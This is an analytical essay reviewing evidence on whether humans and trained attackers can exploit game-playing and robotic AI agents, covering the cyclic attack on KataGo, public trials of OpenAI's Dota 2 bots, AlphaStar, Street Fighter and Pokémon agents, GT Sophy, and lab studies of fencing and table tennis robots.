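Go players objected, many of them in the forum discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*. They argued that KataGo had won by any rules that people use, and that the researchers had judged it by rules it wasn't built for. One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained on these rules and that its network received their exact form as an input. The researchers had also turned off the options that make KataGo pass as a courtesy to human opponents. One critic checked the definitions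 and withdrew the claim that KataGo had trained under different rules.

The researchers were right about the rules, but the critics had a better argument about how much the result mattered. The attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the attacker won only 15% with the less compute-intensive of its two search methods. Even with the more compute-intensive one, it won just 8% against KataGo at 16 visits. Nobody would call KataGo superhuman at those settings. According to a participant in the discussion, Wu couldn't reproduce the failure when KataGo used even a tiny amount of search, and he wasn't troubled by it.

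The researchers then added a fixed rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. A new attacker trained against this version found the cyclic attack.

### The cyclic attack

The new attack wins by capturing stones, so it doesn't depend on the scoring rules. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, describes a typical win in *Game analysis*. The attacker plays poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20, the attacker starts building a small block of stones that look dead. KataGo surrounds them with stones that link up into a ring.

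From move 74, the attacker slowly surrounded the ring. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved it with simple moves, and Wang and colleagues think a player with only a few months' experience might have found one. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the ring. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

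The attacker used 600 visits per move in all the matches below. None of the KataGo versions had the passing fix, so the attack doesn't depend on a weakness the fix introduced.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |
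| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |

Wu suggests that KataGo's network counts a ring's liberties more than once. The network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board mostly exchanges information with its immediate neighbours. In Wu's account, the network counts liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, because each total travels outwards and stops. In a ring, the total can travel all the way round and be added again, so a group with six liberties might look as safe as one with twelve or eighteen. A correct method would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn and would almost never have helped in self-play.

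There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the mistake. Wang and colleagues took positions with a cyclic group and broke the ring by changing the colour of one stone, without altering any group's safety or liberty count. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The details are less certain, and Wu was a little over 70% confident in the general account. The convolutional design can't fully explain the mistake, because *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of network, also lost to cyclic attacks.

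### Deeper search and other programs

Search helps KataGo but doesn't stop the attack. At 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 out of 50 games. With so few games, the attacker's true win rate could plausibly be from just under 60% to a little over 80%.

During training, the attacker seems to have adapted to deeper search by setting longer traps. Pelrine examined 25 wins by an earlier version of the attacker against KataGo at 1,600 visits, and 25 by the final version against KataGo at 10 million. He counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the earliest possible capture. The average was 6.4 moves in the first set and 8.4 in the second, so KataGo had to read further ahead to see the danger. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and gave it a billion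 visits to find a saving move, but it chose a losing move in all five.

The results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are weaker than the others but surprisingly good for an attacker that had never played either program. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it was constantly wrong about its opponent's moves. Even the best human players would struggle to win 1% of games against these programs. Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, on individual positions and found that all three badly misjudged rings.

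### An attacker that novices can beat

Tony Wang, the study's first author and a Go novice, played the cyclic attacker twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He beat the earlier pass attacker by more than 250 points in both games. The team also put the cyclic attacker on KGS, an online Go server, for a month. It played over 2,300 games against the public and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice level.

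The attacker was at a slight disadvantage in these games because its search modeled its human opponents as KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, since the attacker also did badly against some older versions of KataGo. The weakest of these sometimes survived because they made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some happened to save the group.

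### How a person learned the attack

Pelrine is a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur ranking, according to the Financial Times. He studied the attacker's game records and then played without computer help. He built a small group inside the program's area to draw the program into surrounding it. He then surrounded the resulting ring and secured its capture before the program defended. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

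The project's web page *Human games* gives his results:

| Opponent | Setting | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005 | Ordinary games on KGS | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 | Nine free stones for the program | Won |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 visits | Won |
| KataGo | 100,000 visits | Won |

JBXKata005 was a custom version of KataGo, run by someone outside the team, and the strongest program then available on KGS. Press reports such as Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* called it simply KataGo. In the one game Pelrine lost, he still captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. The nine-stone game is perhaps the most remarkable, because a top professional given the program's head start would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. The wins at 100,000 visits show that the attack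 can work by hand at those settings, but they don't establish a success rate.

Other players have since used the cyclic attack against several programs, including the Chinese program Fine Art. People can learn at least one other machine-found attack. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes a game in which Pelrine beats KataGo with one that tricks it into giving away two stones for no good reason.

None of this shows that people can find such an exploit unaided. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it as a practice partner. People on Go servers could play an unchanging program repeatedly and adjust their strategy, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used either of their attacks before. The Go community knew about other weaknesses, such as certain complicated openings, but developers had countermeasures for many of them.

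Most of those players weren't trying to break KataGo, so their failure to find the attack is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, it would have been hard to find by accident. A player has to keep making moves that look bad, and fall further behind, for a hundred moves or more before seeing any sign that the plan is working. Simple tricks gave no useful hint either. Wang and colleagues tried playing at random, playing around the edge and mirroring the opponent's moves, and none of these worked well once KataGo used even four visits.

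After a machine found the plan, people could learn it because it was a general idea they could apply to new positions. The contortions that beat the simulated humanoids had no such simple description.

### Who won, and is KataGo still superhuman?

Some readers doubted that a person had really beaten the machine. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one commenter imagined someone using millions of queries to a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen to find a way to beat him. The commenter thought it would be borderline to say that this person had beaten Carlsen. The post's author replied that chess players routinely prepare with computers. They still have to remember what they learn and apply it to positions they haven't seen, as Pelrine did.

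The need for input and output access to the victim more seriously limits how far the Go result generalises. The attacker needed a copy of KataGo and about a million games. But Pelrine needed no access to JBXKata005's network, and the attack also worked on Leela Zero without any training against it. An attacker can therefore practise on a public program and use what it learns against a similar private one.

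Another objection was that the result was not new, since game theorists have long known that simple self-play can leave a policy exploitable. The researchers answered that most machine-learning experts they had spoken to beforehand expected the attack to fail. The theory also didn't predict how large the weakness would be, or that a novice-level player could exploit it.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play from perfect play, which means choosing an optimal move in every legal position. KataGo is still superhuman, because it beats everyone who plays ordinary Go. It was never perfect, and people who know about its weakness can beat it. Wu has since trained KataGo on cyclic positions, but new attackers have beaten the retrained versions too.

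### What Go made easy

Pelrine needed no physical skill and had time between moves to count liberties, whereas a table tennis player has only a fraction of a second to choose and play a shot.

Practising was also easier in Go than it would be against a physical robot. The attacker's million games ran on many processors at once. If each game against a robot took five minutes, a million would take nine and a half years without a break, and the robot would wear out long before then. An attacker could train in a simulator instead, but it might then exploit a flaw in the simulator that the real robot doesn't share. The curriculum also relied on KataGo's published training history, which let the attacker start against weaker versions, while someone attacking a company's robot might have only the finished machine.

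Researchers could also set up exactly the same Go position repeatedly, change one stone and see how KataGo's evaluation changed, which nobody can do with a physical rally. This mattered less to Pelrine, because the cyclic attack works even when both sides vary their moves a good deal.

A single capture can decide a game of Go, whereas a trick that wins one point in table tennis has to work many times to win a match. An unreliable exploit is therefore much less useful in table tennis. But the player finds out within seconds whether a trick worked and can try it again on the next point, while someone testing the cyclic attack may have to wait two hundred moves.

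## People searching for exploits in real-time video games

Real-time video games put players under time pressure without requiring athletic ability, and a player whose experiment fails loses only a game. People have searched for weaknesses in learned agents in several of these games, with no machine-trained attacker to copy. The largest searches were between 2017 and 2019, against agents that are now old.

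### The Dota 2 bot of 2017

In Dota 2, two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards each base and fight whatever they meet. OpenAI began with a one-against-one version, in which both sides play the same hero and a player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a tower.

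OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the bot's results against professionals during one week in August. It beat Arteezy, a top player, 10–0. It also beat Sumail, a leading one-against-one player, 6–0, although earlier opponents had expected him to work out how to beat it. Sumail called it unbeatable, but he won two of three games against the previous day's version. OpenAI was improving the bot throughout the week, so the professionals never had long to study any one version.

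Another professional, Pajkatt, had already beaten the bot once that Monday. He bought a magic wand unusually early, an item that gains charges when opponents use their abilities and converts those charges into health. He then lured the bot into a fight and healed himself partway through. The bot was normally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an early wand because the item sets OpenAI used in training didn't include one. OpenAI added it, and by Thursday the bot was attacking from places its opponent couldn't see, which stops the wand from charging, a rule its developers hadn't known about.

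OpenAI also let visitors to The International, the game's annual championship, play over 1,000 games against the bot and try anything to beat it. It offered 50 cosmetic items as prizes, and Dot Esports reports that non-professionals had won them all by the end of the day. If the prizes were won in those 1,000 games, at most one game in twenty earned a prize, though some players may have won after the prizes ran out.

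OpenAI sorted the successful tricks into three types. Some players drew the bot's creeps away just as they appeared, until dozens were chasing the player around the map and the bot's tower slowly fell. Others bought two items that made them much faster than the bot at the start, killed it early, and then needed only one more kill to win. A few strong players killed it at the start by landing three to five of their hero's ranged attacks in quick succession.

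The creep trick is the clearest exploit, because it lets players win without outfighting the bot. The last method takes so much skill that it looks more like ordinary good play than an exploit. OpenAI credits it to players rated 6,000 to 7,000, at a time when 58% of all players were rated below 3,000. One player also tried to distract the bot by rushing at it with a courier, the unit that carries items, but this failed.

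OpenAI thought it could fix these faults the way it fixed the wand problem, by adding the missing situations to training. It didn't expect this to be enough for the five-against-five game, which has far more strange situations.

### OpenAI Five against the public

OpenAI Five, the successor, played the full game with 17 of its 117 heroes. On April 13, 2019, it beat the reigning world champions, OG, two games to none. Irpan (2019) quotes an interview in which OG's N0tail said his team would certainly win at least one of five further games. Given 50 games, he thought they would start winning "very very reliably". He believed the bots had exploitable flaws in how they handled vision (what each team can see of the map). Irpan expected a member of the public to find a simple trick that the bots couldn't handle.

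OpenAI (2019) set up a public trial called Arena to find out how exploitable the system was. Anyone could play from the evening of April 18 to the end of April 21. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, OpenAI had switched off the bots' learning. Everyone therefore faced the same frozen policy and could repeat whatever worked.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It lost 42 games, to 29 different teams. The win rate is slightly inflated because the wins include 3,140 games that people abandoned, some of them before play had properly begun. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 99.0%.

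Humans first won after 459 games, more than six hours into the trial. ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional Thai team. The players who won were generally very good. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* counts 115 of them, with an average rating of 6,500. In 2017, by contrast, non-professionals took all the prizes.

One team won ten games in a row with a consistent method. According to ONE Esports, the players avoided large fights and attacked buildings in separate parts of the map. They also killed the bots' creeps before they could reach the human base. In Dota 2, buildings are much harder to damage when the attackers have no creeps nearby, so the bots struggled to finish the game. The players used invisibility to escape ambushes and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once the players had exposed the bots' main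 building, the bots were slow to defend it.

Avoiding fights made sense against OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues write that it relied heavily on large group battles and, early in its training, fell badly behind when opponents refused to fight. It later learned to gather resources when it was losing, but it still favored group battles. Splitting up to attack buildings is also a normal strategy among human players, so using it here was less bizarre than the ring attack in Go.

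Ten straight wins against a system that won 99% of its games are too many to put down to luck. If the players had an independent 1% chance of winning each game, the probability of winning ten specified games in a row would have been one in 10^20. An exploit is the better explanation, because the players used a consistent method and the bots reacted poorly to it. The players may also have been much better than the average challenger, which could have been checked by having the same team play ordinary Dota against the bots.

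Part of the weakness may also have come from outside the learned policy. OpenAI's programmers had written fixed rules that set the order in which heroes bought items and controlled the courier. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, acknowledged in a post quoted by ONE Esports that these scripted parts were a clear weakness that training wouldn't change. He thought the bots could still learn to deal with invisibility.

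The other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so most won only once. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that three other teams won three games in a row, but the totals from Berner and colleagues allow for only two. Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the easy exploits that usually work on hand-programmed bots. That seems fair, but it doesn't mean OpenAI Five was hard for a good, prepared team to exploit.

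Most teams had very little time to prepare. Teams played an average of 2.3 competitive games each, far fewer than the 50 in N0tail's prediction. OpenAI retired the system as a competitor after the event, so his prediction remains untested.

In May and June 2019, OpenAI trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, a far higher rate than people had achieved. Measured against the 50% win rate of an even match, OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 48 percentage points, close to the maximum of 50. But Rerun had trained to play Dota well in general, so its wins are evidence that it was a stronger player, not that it had found an exploit.

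### AlphaStar and the flying transport

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, notes that AlphaStar used a different agent in each of these ten games and in a later one against MaNa. The agents had different strategies, so neither player could learn one agent's habits in one game and use them in the next.

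Speed also contributed to the early wins. Korzekwa examined how many commands each side gave during fights and found that in every match AlphaStar won against MaNa, it had at least one five-second burst at nearly 500 actions a minute or more. He found no clear case of a human professional doing this in combat. The fastest human rates there were hard to measure but probably stayed below about 450. A player with such precise control can win fights despite poor decisions, which its results then hide.

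MaNa won the live rematch against AlphaStar in January 2019. He repeatedly flew a warp prism, a transport aircraft, into AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar brought its army back to defend, MaNa withdrew, and the army set off again. A human professional would probably have left a few suitable units at home. The repeated trips kept AlphaStar's army from attacking and gave MaNa time to build a stronger one.

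This apparent exploit worked in only one game, against an agent that differed from the earlier ones. The new version had to move a camera around the map, as a person does, while the others saw the whole map at once. It had also trained for less time than the agents that beat MaNa. Korzekwa suspects that these two handicaps mainly explain the loss, but he also takes seriously the possibility that all the agents had obvious flaws and that MaNa needed a few games to find one. A series of rematches against the same agent, with and without the camera limit, could have distinguished between these explanations.

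### What an anonymous ladder can show

DeepMind next put AlphaStar on the European ladder, the public ranking system that matches players of similar skill. Players could opt in to facing it, but it used ordinary accounts, so most opponents wouldn't know when they were playing it. This version used an in-game camera and had tighter limits on how fast it could act. Scientific American reports that it placed within the top 0.5% of players on the server after 27 days of training. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that the final version ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached the top league with all three of the game's races.

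Anonymity was sensible for measuring ordinary strength, because DeepMind wanted people to play as they normally would, and they may play differently if they know they are facing a machine. But it made the games a poor test of exploitability. A player looking for an exploit should play unusually, and someone who thinks the opponent is human has little reason to try a strange manoeuvre five times to see whether it always gets the same reply.

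The matching system also prevents most players from building on what they learn. A player who beats AlphaStar may not meet it again, or may meet it under another account or playing another race, for which DeepMind had trained a separate network. Even a perfect exploit would hardly affect AlphaStar's rank if few people knew it. If a hypothetical agent won 90% of its games against ordinary opponents, and one opponent in a hundred could beat it every time, its overall win rate would fall only to 89.1%.

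The disguise wasn't perfect. Scientific American reported that after 50 games, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. DeepMind then took further steps to keep the trial blind. Players also studied recordings of games against suspected AlphaStar accounts. Lowko, a Dutch streamer, beat one of these accounts and noticed afterwards that it never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that nearly every strong player relies on.

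Korzekwa writes that in these recordings the agent also sometimes trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, crowded its units into dangerous narrow passages, or kept using a plan that was already failing. Players chose which games to share, so we can't tell from them how often the agent made such mistakes. MaNa said in DeepMind's announcement that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses. Spotting a weakness in a recording is easier than using it to win, and no player on the ladder had a good chance to try.

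*Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) overstates the evidence when it groups AlphaStar with the Dota 2 and Go programs as agents against which people could find consistently successful counter-strategies. The claim is true for Go, and one team's winning streak supports it for Dota 2. The evidence for AlphaStar is one exhibition game and a collection of odd habits.

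More recently, *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an agent for an online strategy game over two months of public ladder play, in which it met the same players repeatedly. The paper reports the agent's rating and its record against each of the strongest human players. These records are more useful than a rank for detecting exploits, because a player who has found one should start winning more often. However, a single total for each player can hide that improvement. Forty losses followed by ten wins give the same total as ten wins scattered at random across fifty games, but only the first pattern suggests that the player has learned something.

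### Trained attackers and low kicks in Street Fighter

Street Fighter is better suited to experiments than StarCraft because its rounds are short and take few resources to run. *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that play Street Fighter II from the images on the screen. Both sides played Ryu and could perform his complicated special moves with a single command.

The researchers compared five ways of training two-player agents. In the simplest, two agents learn at the same time and each treats the other as part of its environment. The second makes one agent learn faster than the other. The other three train agents against a population of opponents. Fictitious self-play uses past versions of the agents, policy-space response oracles repeatedly add best responses to a pool, and league training, which was used to train AlphaStar, includes agents that look for weaknesses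 in the main agent.

Li and colleagues took the highest-rated agent from each method, froze it and trained a new attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. They repeated this with three random starting points. The table gives results for agents playing on the left and right sides of the screen. The ratings work like chess ratings, and the attackers' win rates are averages.

| Training method | Rating (left / right) | Trained attacker wins (left / right) |
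|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two learning speeds | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Policy-space response oracles | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |

The attackers beat every agent, and they won 99% of the time against one trained only against the game's built-in opponent. Higher ratings gave surprisingly little protection. On the left side, the league agent was rated 600 points above the independent learner. A player with that lead would normally win about 97% of games between the two, but the attacker's win rate was only two percentage points lower against the league agent.

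Li and colleagues call these win rates exploitability. Subtracting the 50% win rate of an even game would give 38 to 50 percentage points, out of a maximum of 50.

People also searched for weaknesses in the agents. The agents defended themselves sensibly when a person attacked, but players could beat them "rather consistently" by holding a defensive posture and using low kicks at the right moments. The study doesn't report the number of players or games, so we can't tell how long a typical person would take to find this tactic.

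Li and colleagues conclude that current methods struggle to produce agents that opponents can't exploit in such games. The results support this for the agents they tested, but those agents were far from superhuman. The game's built-in opponent had ratings of 1395 and 1541, higher than those of most of the agents. Some people may therefore have won without finding an exploit, because the agent they faced was mediocre. Ding, a co-author, reports the same tests and conclusion in his 2026 thesis, so it isn't an independent replication.

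*VGC-Bench* (2025) found a similar pattern in competitive Pokémon, which is turn-based and so lacks the time pressure. Trained attackers won about 100% of games against the strongest agent in each of four settings. The best agent then won all five matches against an intermediate human player, two of five against an advanced one, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. Strong players could adapt and beat it after enough successive games, because it played noticeably worse in certain situations. With one player at each level, this is weak evidence about people in general, but N0tail had predicted the same kind of improvement over repeated games for OG.

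### Racing in Gran Turismo

Sony's agent GT Sophy races cars in Gran Turismo, a driving simulator. It comes closer to controlling a physical machine than the other agents here, since its cars have momentum and can lose their grip. At its first event against champion drivers, in July 2021, it was faster in time trials, but its team lost the team competition. It won the rematch that October with its team, after the developers had improved the agent, so the drivers couldn't use what they had learned in July against the same policy.

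*AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites GT Sophy among agents that abandoned established human strategies. An unfamiliar style can be an advantage until opponents have had time to work out a response. Sony later put versions of GT Sophy into Gran Turismo 7, where the public could race them many times. Whether drivers have found lasting weaknesses in those versions is an open question. The two champion events don't settle it, because they were short and the agent changed between them.

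### Attempts, frozen policies and shared tricks

The number of attempts matters less than who makes them and whether those players can build on earlier attempts. OpenAI Five played seven times as many public games as the 2017 bot, but most teams stopped after two or three. A thousand teams trying one idea each may cover many obvious tricks, but a plan that needs several rounds of adjustment may require one team to keep playing.

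| Agent | Opportunity to search | Policy people faced | What people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dota 2 bot, public event | Over 1,000 games | The bot before OpenAI repaired the tricks | Three types of trick |
| OpenAI Five | 7,257 games in just over three days | One frozen policy | One method that won ten games in a row |
| AlphaStar, exhibitions | 11 games by two professionals | A different policy each time | One manoeuvre, repeated within a game |
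| AlphaStar, ladder | Anonymous games, few known rematches | Several versions and three races | Odd habits in recordings |
| Street Fighter agents | Number of games not given | Frozen policies | Well-timed low kicks |

Sumail beat the older bot in two games of three but lost all six against the newer one, which hints at how much a change in a bot's policy can matter. Nine games are too few to tell how much of the difference came from the bot's improvement and how much from his own learning. Even so, people testing a constantly changing agent have to find its weaknesses faster than its developers remove them.

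During the Arena, players discussed OpenAI Five's weaknesses on Reddit and Discord, ONE Esports reports. Yet its win rate stayed at about 99% throughout the weekend, most likely because the winning method was hard to carry out. Five people had to coordinate for a whole game, keep attacking in different places and avoid being drawn into fights. Pulling creeps away from the 2017 bot took only one player, and visitors had claimed every prize within a day.

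## Laboratory studies of people playing repeatedly against a robot

Researchers can test whether people learn to beat a physical robot by having the same person play the same frozen policy several times and recording every score. Yang, Habibi and colleagues (2022) did this with a fencing game in *Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction*. They wanted to build an exercise partner that stayed challenging, so they needed to know how quickly people would learn to beat it.

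### The fencing game

A person and a robot face each other, each holding a polystyrene bat, with a spherical target in the air between them. The person attacks the target and the robot defends it. Over 20 seconds, the person earns one point for every hundredth of a second that their bat is inside the target without touching the robot's bat. If the bats touch while the person's is in the target, the person loses ten points. Another rule discourages the robot from keeping its bat in the target for more than two seconds. An attacker who met no resistance would score about 2,000.

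The person can't see the target, so they hear a high tone when they are scoring and a low tone when they are losing points. The robot stays where it is, and the person has to keep both feet planted.

The robot was a PR2, a general-purpose research machine about the size of an adult, with seven joints in each arm. Yang and colleagues limited the arm's output to avoid hurting anyone, and people could move slightly faster than the arm. The policy received the time and the positions and velocities of both bats, and kept adjusting where the robot's bat should go.

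Yang and colleagues trained the defender in simulation against an attacker with the same PR2 body. In the first phase, the attacker and defender took turns learning against each other's latest version, with extra rewards to help them learn to move. After two rounds, the defender was competent but still made mistakes. In the second phase, the only reward was the game score, and each side trained against randomly chosen earlier versions of the other. Training against earlier versions makes the two less likely to cycle through the same strategies, which can happen in simple self-play.

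Different random choices in training tend to produce different habits, so the researchers ran the second phase six times to get six defenders. Each defender played 100 simulated games against each of the six attackers, and the researchers measured eight features of its movement, such as average speed and smoothness. They kept the three defenders that differed most. They expected people to master any fixed policy within about five games and hoped that switching to a new style would then set them back.

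These features describe how the arm moves, which may have little to do with where its defence is weak. Two defenders could move quite differently and still be vulnerable to the same attack.

### Five games against each policy

In the first study, 16 people each played five games against four policies. Before these games, they had five minutes to explore the target and played two practice games against a slowed-down robot. They faced the defender from the first training phase first, then the other three in random order.

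Scores did not improve significantly over the five games against any of the policies (p-values ranged from 0.43 to 0.96, where a p-value is the chance of seeing differences at least this large if nothing had really changed). This surprised Yang and colleagues. Because they found no learning, they could not test whether a change of style interrupts it. Participants had plenty of room to improve, since the average score against each policy was below the best participant's average, and most thought that raising their scores would be easy.

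Five games add up to only 100 seconds of fencing, so this is a weak test of what people can learn. It is still useful evidence that not everyone can quickly work out a fixed policy.

People whose scores varied more from game to game also had higher average and best scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that these people were exploring different strategies and that this helped them score higher. The five people with the highest best scores varied their movements at least 29% more than the five with the lowest on each measure the researchers compared.

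The link with best scores is partly automatic. If two players have the same average, the more erratic one will usually have the higher best score. The link with average scores could also arise because success makes scores more variable. A clean attack earns 100 points a second, so a player who sometimes gets through will have higher and more uneven scores. Exploring probably helps, but to show it the researchers would need to tell some people to vary their play and others to stick to one plan.

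### Ten games against each policy

Ten of the 16 people took part in a second study, playing ten games in a row against one of the learned defenders and ten against a hand-written one. The hand-written policy keeps the robot's bat between the target and the nearest point of the attacker's bat, with some random variation in its angle and position. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) reuses this policy as a strong opponent for testing other training methods. The policy would dominate the game if the robot were as fast as the person, but the robot, a PR2, was slightly slower.

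This time people's scores rose against both defenders, by about 15.7 points a game against the learned policy and 30.0 against the hand-written one. Straight lines with these slopes, drawn through the published averages, roughly show how the two defenders compared over time.

| Defender | Average human score | First game (fitted) | Tenth game (fitted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 349 | 278 | 420 |
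| Hand-written policy | 384 | 249 | 519 |

At first, the hand-written policy was about as hard to score against as the learned one, perhaps slightly harder. By the tenth game it was conceding about 100 points more. Testing each person for only one game would have missed this. Four participants described the hand-written policy as repetitive or predictable, and five called the learned one defensive.

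Yang and colleagues conclude that the learned policy was significantly better at stopping people from making progress. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because all ten people had already played five games against that policy in the first study, whereas the hand-written one was new to them. They may have made some of their easier discoveries about the learned policy before the second study began, which would have left less room to improve during it.

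The published p-values (0.0005 for the learned policy and about one in a billion for the hand-written one) match what a simple regression gives if all 100 games against each policy are treated as independent, but the games came from only ten people. The same average slope could result from two people learning very fast and eight learning nothing, and a new group of ten might then produce a quite different slope. Even if the games were independent, the two policies' slopes would differ by only about 2.3 standard errors.

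The second study doesn't contradict the first. If scores in the first study were about as noisy as in the second, a rise of 15.7 points a game over five games would have been only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, so the first study would probably have missed it. The first study would have had a good chance of detecting a rise of 30 points a game, but it didn't include the hand-written policy.

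Some of the improvement may be unrelated to the robot's weaknesses. A person who gets a better sense of where the invisible target is will score more against any defender. But the same people gained nearly twice as much against the hand-written policy, so part of what they learned there was probably specific to it. A better test would be to train people against one defender and then have them face another. Whether they kept their gains would show if they had mostly learned to fence or had learned about the first defender.

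The participants also had no particular reason to look for flaws, because the experiment was about exercise. Yang and colleagues recommend that later studies have each person play more games and make learning easier, for example by slowing the robot down or giving it fewer joints.

### DeepMind's table tennis robot

Table tennis is a better test of human skill because people arrive with years of practice. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan et al., 2024) describes a robot that Google DeepMind built from an industrial arm mounted on rails. Its software has a library of 17 skills, each a separate policy trained for one kind of stroke, such as a topspin forehand or a serve return. A higher-level controller picks a skill each time the opponent hits the ball.

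The controller has records of how well each skill handles different incoming balls, including how often the skill returns them and where the returns land. It uses these records and some simple tactical rules to narrow down which skill to use. It also keeps a running preference for each skill, which rises when the skill works against the current player and falls when it doesn't.

The robot's policy could therefore change somewhat during a match, although its skills stayed fixed. If a certain serve beat one skill, the controller could try another, but changing its preferences among the skills wouldn't help if the serve beat all 17.

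The team first trained the skills in simulation on a sample of balls from games between people. The robot then played against people, and the balls they hit went into the next round of training. The team repeated this cycle, and as the robot improved, its opponents hit harder balls, which made the training harder too.

This is a good way to narrow the sim-to-real gap, because the simulated balls resemble ones that people have hit. Tricks that earlier players tried could also enter the training before the final test. But the method can't supply balls that nobody has hit yet, which are the ones a player looking for an exploit would most like to find.

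For the final test, 29 people who had never played the robot each played a three-game match against it. The robot couldn't serve, so the person served every point. A professional coach had graded the players.

| Level of player | Matches | Matches the robot won |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 7 | 7 |
| Intermediate | 11 | 6 |
| Advanced or better | 11 | 0 |

The robot won 13 matches in all, or 45%. By these results it was a decent amateur.

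### Losing the first game and winning the second

The intermediate players did better after their first game against the robot, which the match totals do not show. All 11 lost their first game, but as a group they won 8 of their 11 second games and 7 of their 11 third games.

Eight players lost the first game and won the second, and none did the reverse. This is unlikely to be chance. If the order of the games made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur in about one in 128 experiments. The true probability is somewhat higher, because this group was singled out afterwards for having the most striking result. Still, this is better evidence that people can improve quickly against a physical robot than anything in the fencing study.

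The improvement also shows that the robot's edge over intermediate players, a 55% match win rate, came from their first game against it. All 11 intermediates lost that game. Five then won both of the later games and so took the match, five won one of the two, and one won neither. Together they won 15 of the 22 later games, or 68%. At that rate, they would have won about 71% of best-of-seven matches, even after losing the first game every time.

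Players may have improved simply by getting used to the robot, without finding a particular flaw in its play. A robot arm on rails gives few of the cues that a human body does, and its timing is unfamiliar. People also warm up over a match. D'Ambrosio and colleagues found that players rated the robot as less frustrating over the games, presumably because they were adapting. Researchers could estimate how much of the gain came from warming up and getting used to a new opponent by having the same players face an unfamiliar person of about the robot's standard.

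The controller was also learning what worked against each player, which should have helped the robot, but any help was too small to stop the intermediate players from catching up. Their wins fell by one from the second game to the third, too small a difference to show whether the robot's adaptation was responsible.

### Underspin

After each game, the researchers asked players what strategies they had used. Players noticed that the robot was weak against underspin, a backward rotation that keeps the ball low and makes it drop off the opponent's bat. Only a few mentioned the ball's speed.

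D'Ambrosio and colleagues compared the robot's return rate with the estimated spin of the incoming ball. The return rate fell sharply as underspin increased. The robot had difficulty with low balls because it had to keep its arm from hitting the table, and it also had trouble judging spin in the time available.

A physical exploit needs a wide margin for error to be usable, and underspin has one. A competent player can produce it reliably, and here the player served every point, so they could start each rally with it. The players also found the weakness by themselves within a few games, whereas Wang and colleagues trained a machine attacker to find one in Go.

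Underspin is a standard shot that also works against people, so using it against the robot is closer to good ordinary play than to the ring attack on KataGo. A clearer exploit would be a serve that any club player could punish but that the robot kept missing. The advanced players' wins don't help to identify an exploit, because they might well have beaten the robot without knowing its weaknesses. The intermediate players' results are more informative. If the ones who started using underspin after the first game were also the ones who started winning, that would suggest they had learned to target the flaw.

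The researchers also offered the players up to five more minutes of free play. Of the 29 players, 26 accepted, and at least half of those used the full five minutes. A longer experiment with prizes for finding unusual winning shots, similar to the one OpenAI ran with its Dota 2 bot, would therefore probably have attracted volunteers.

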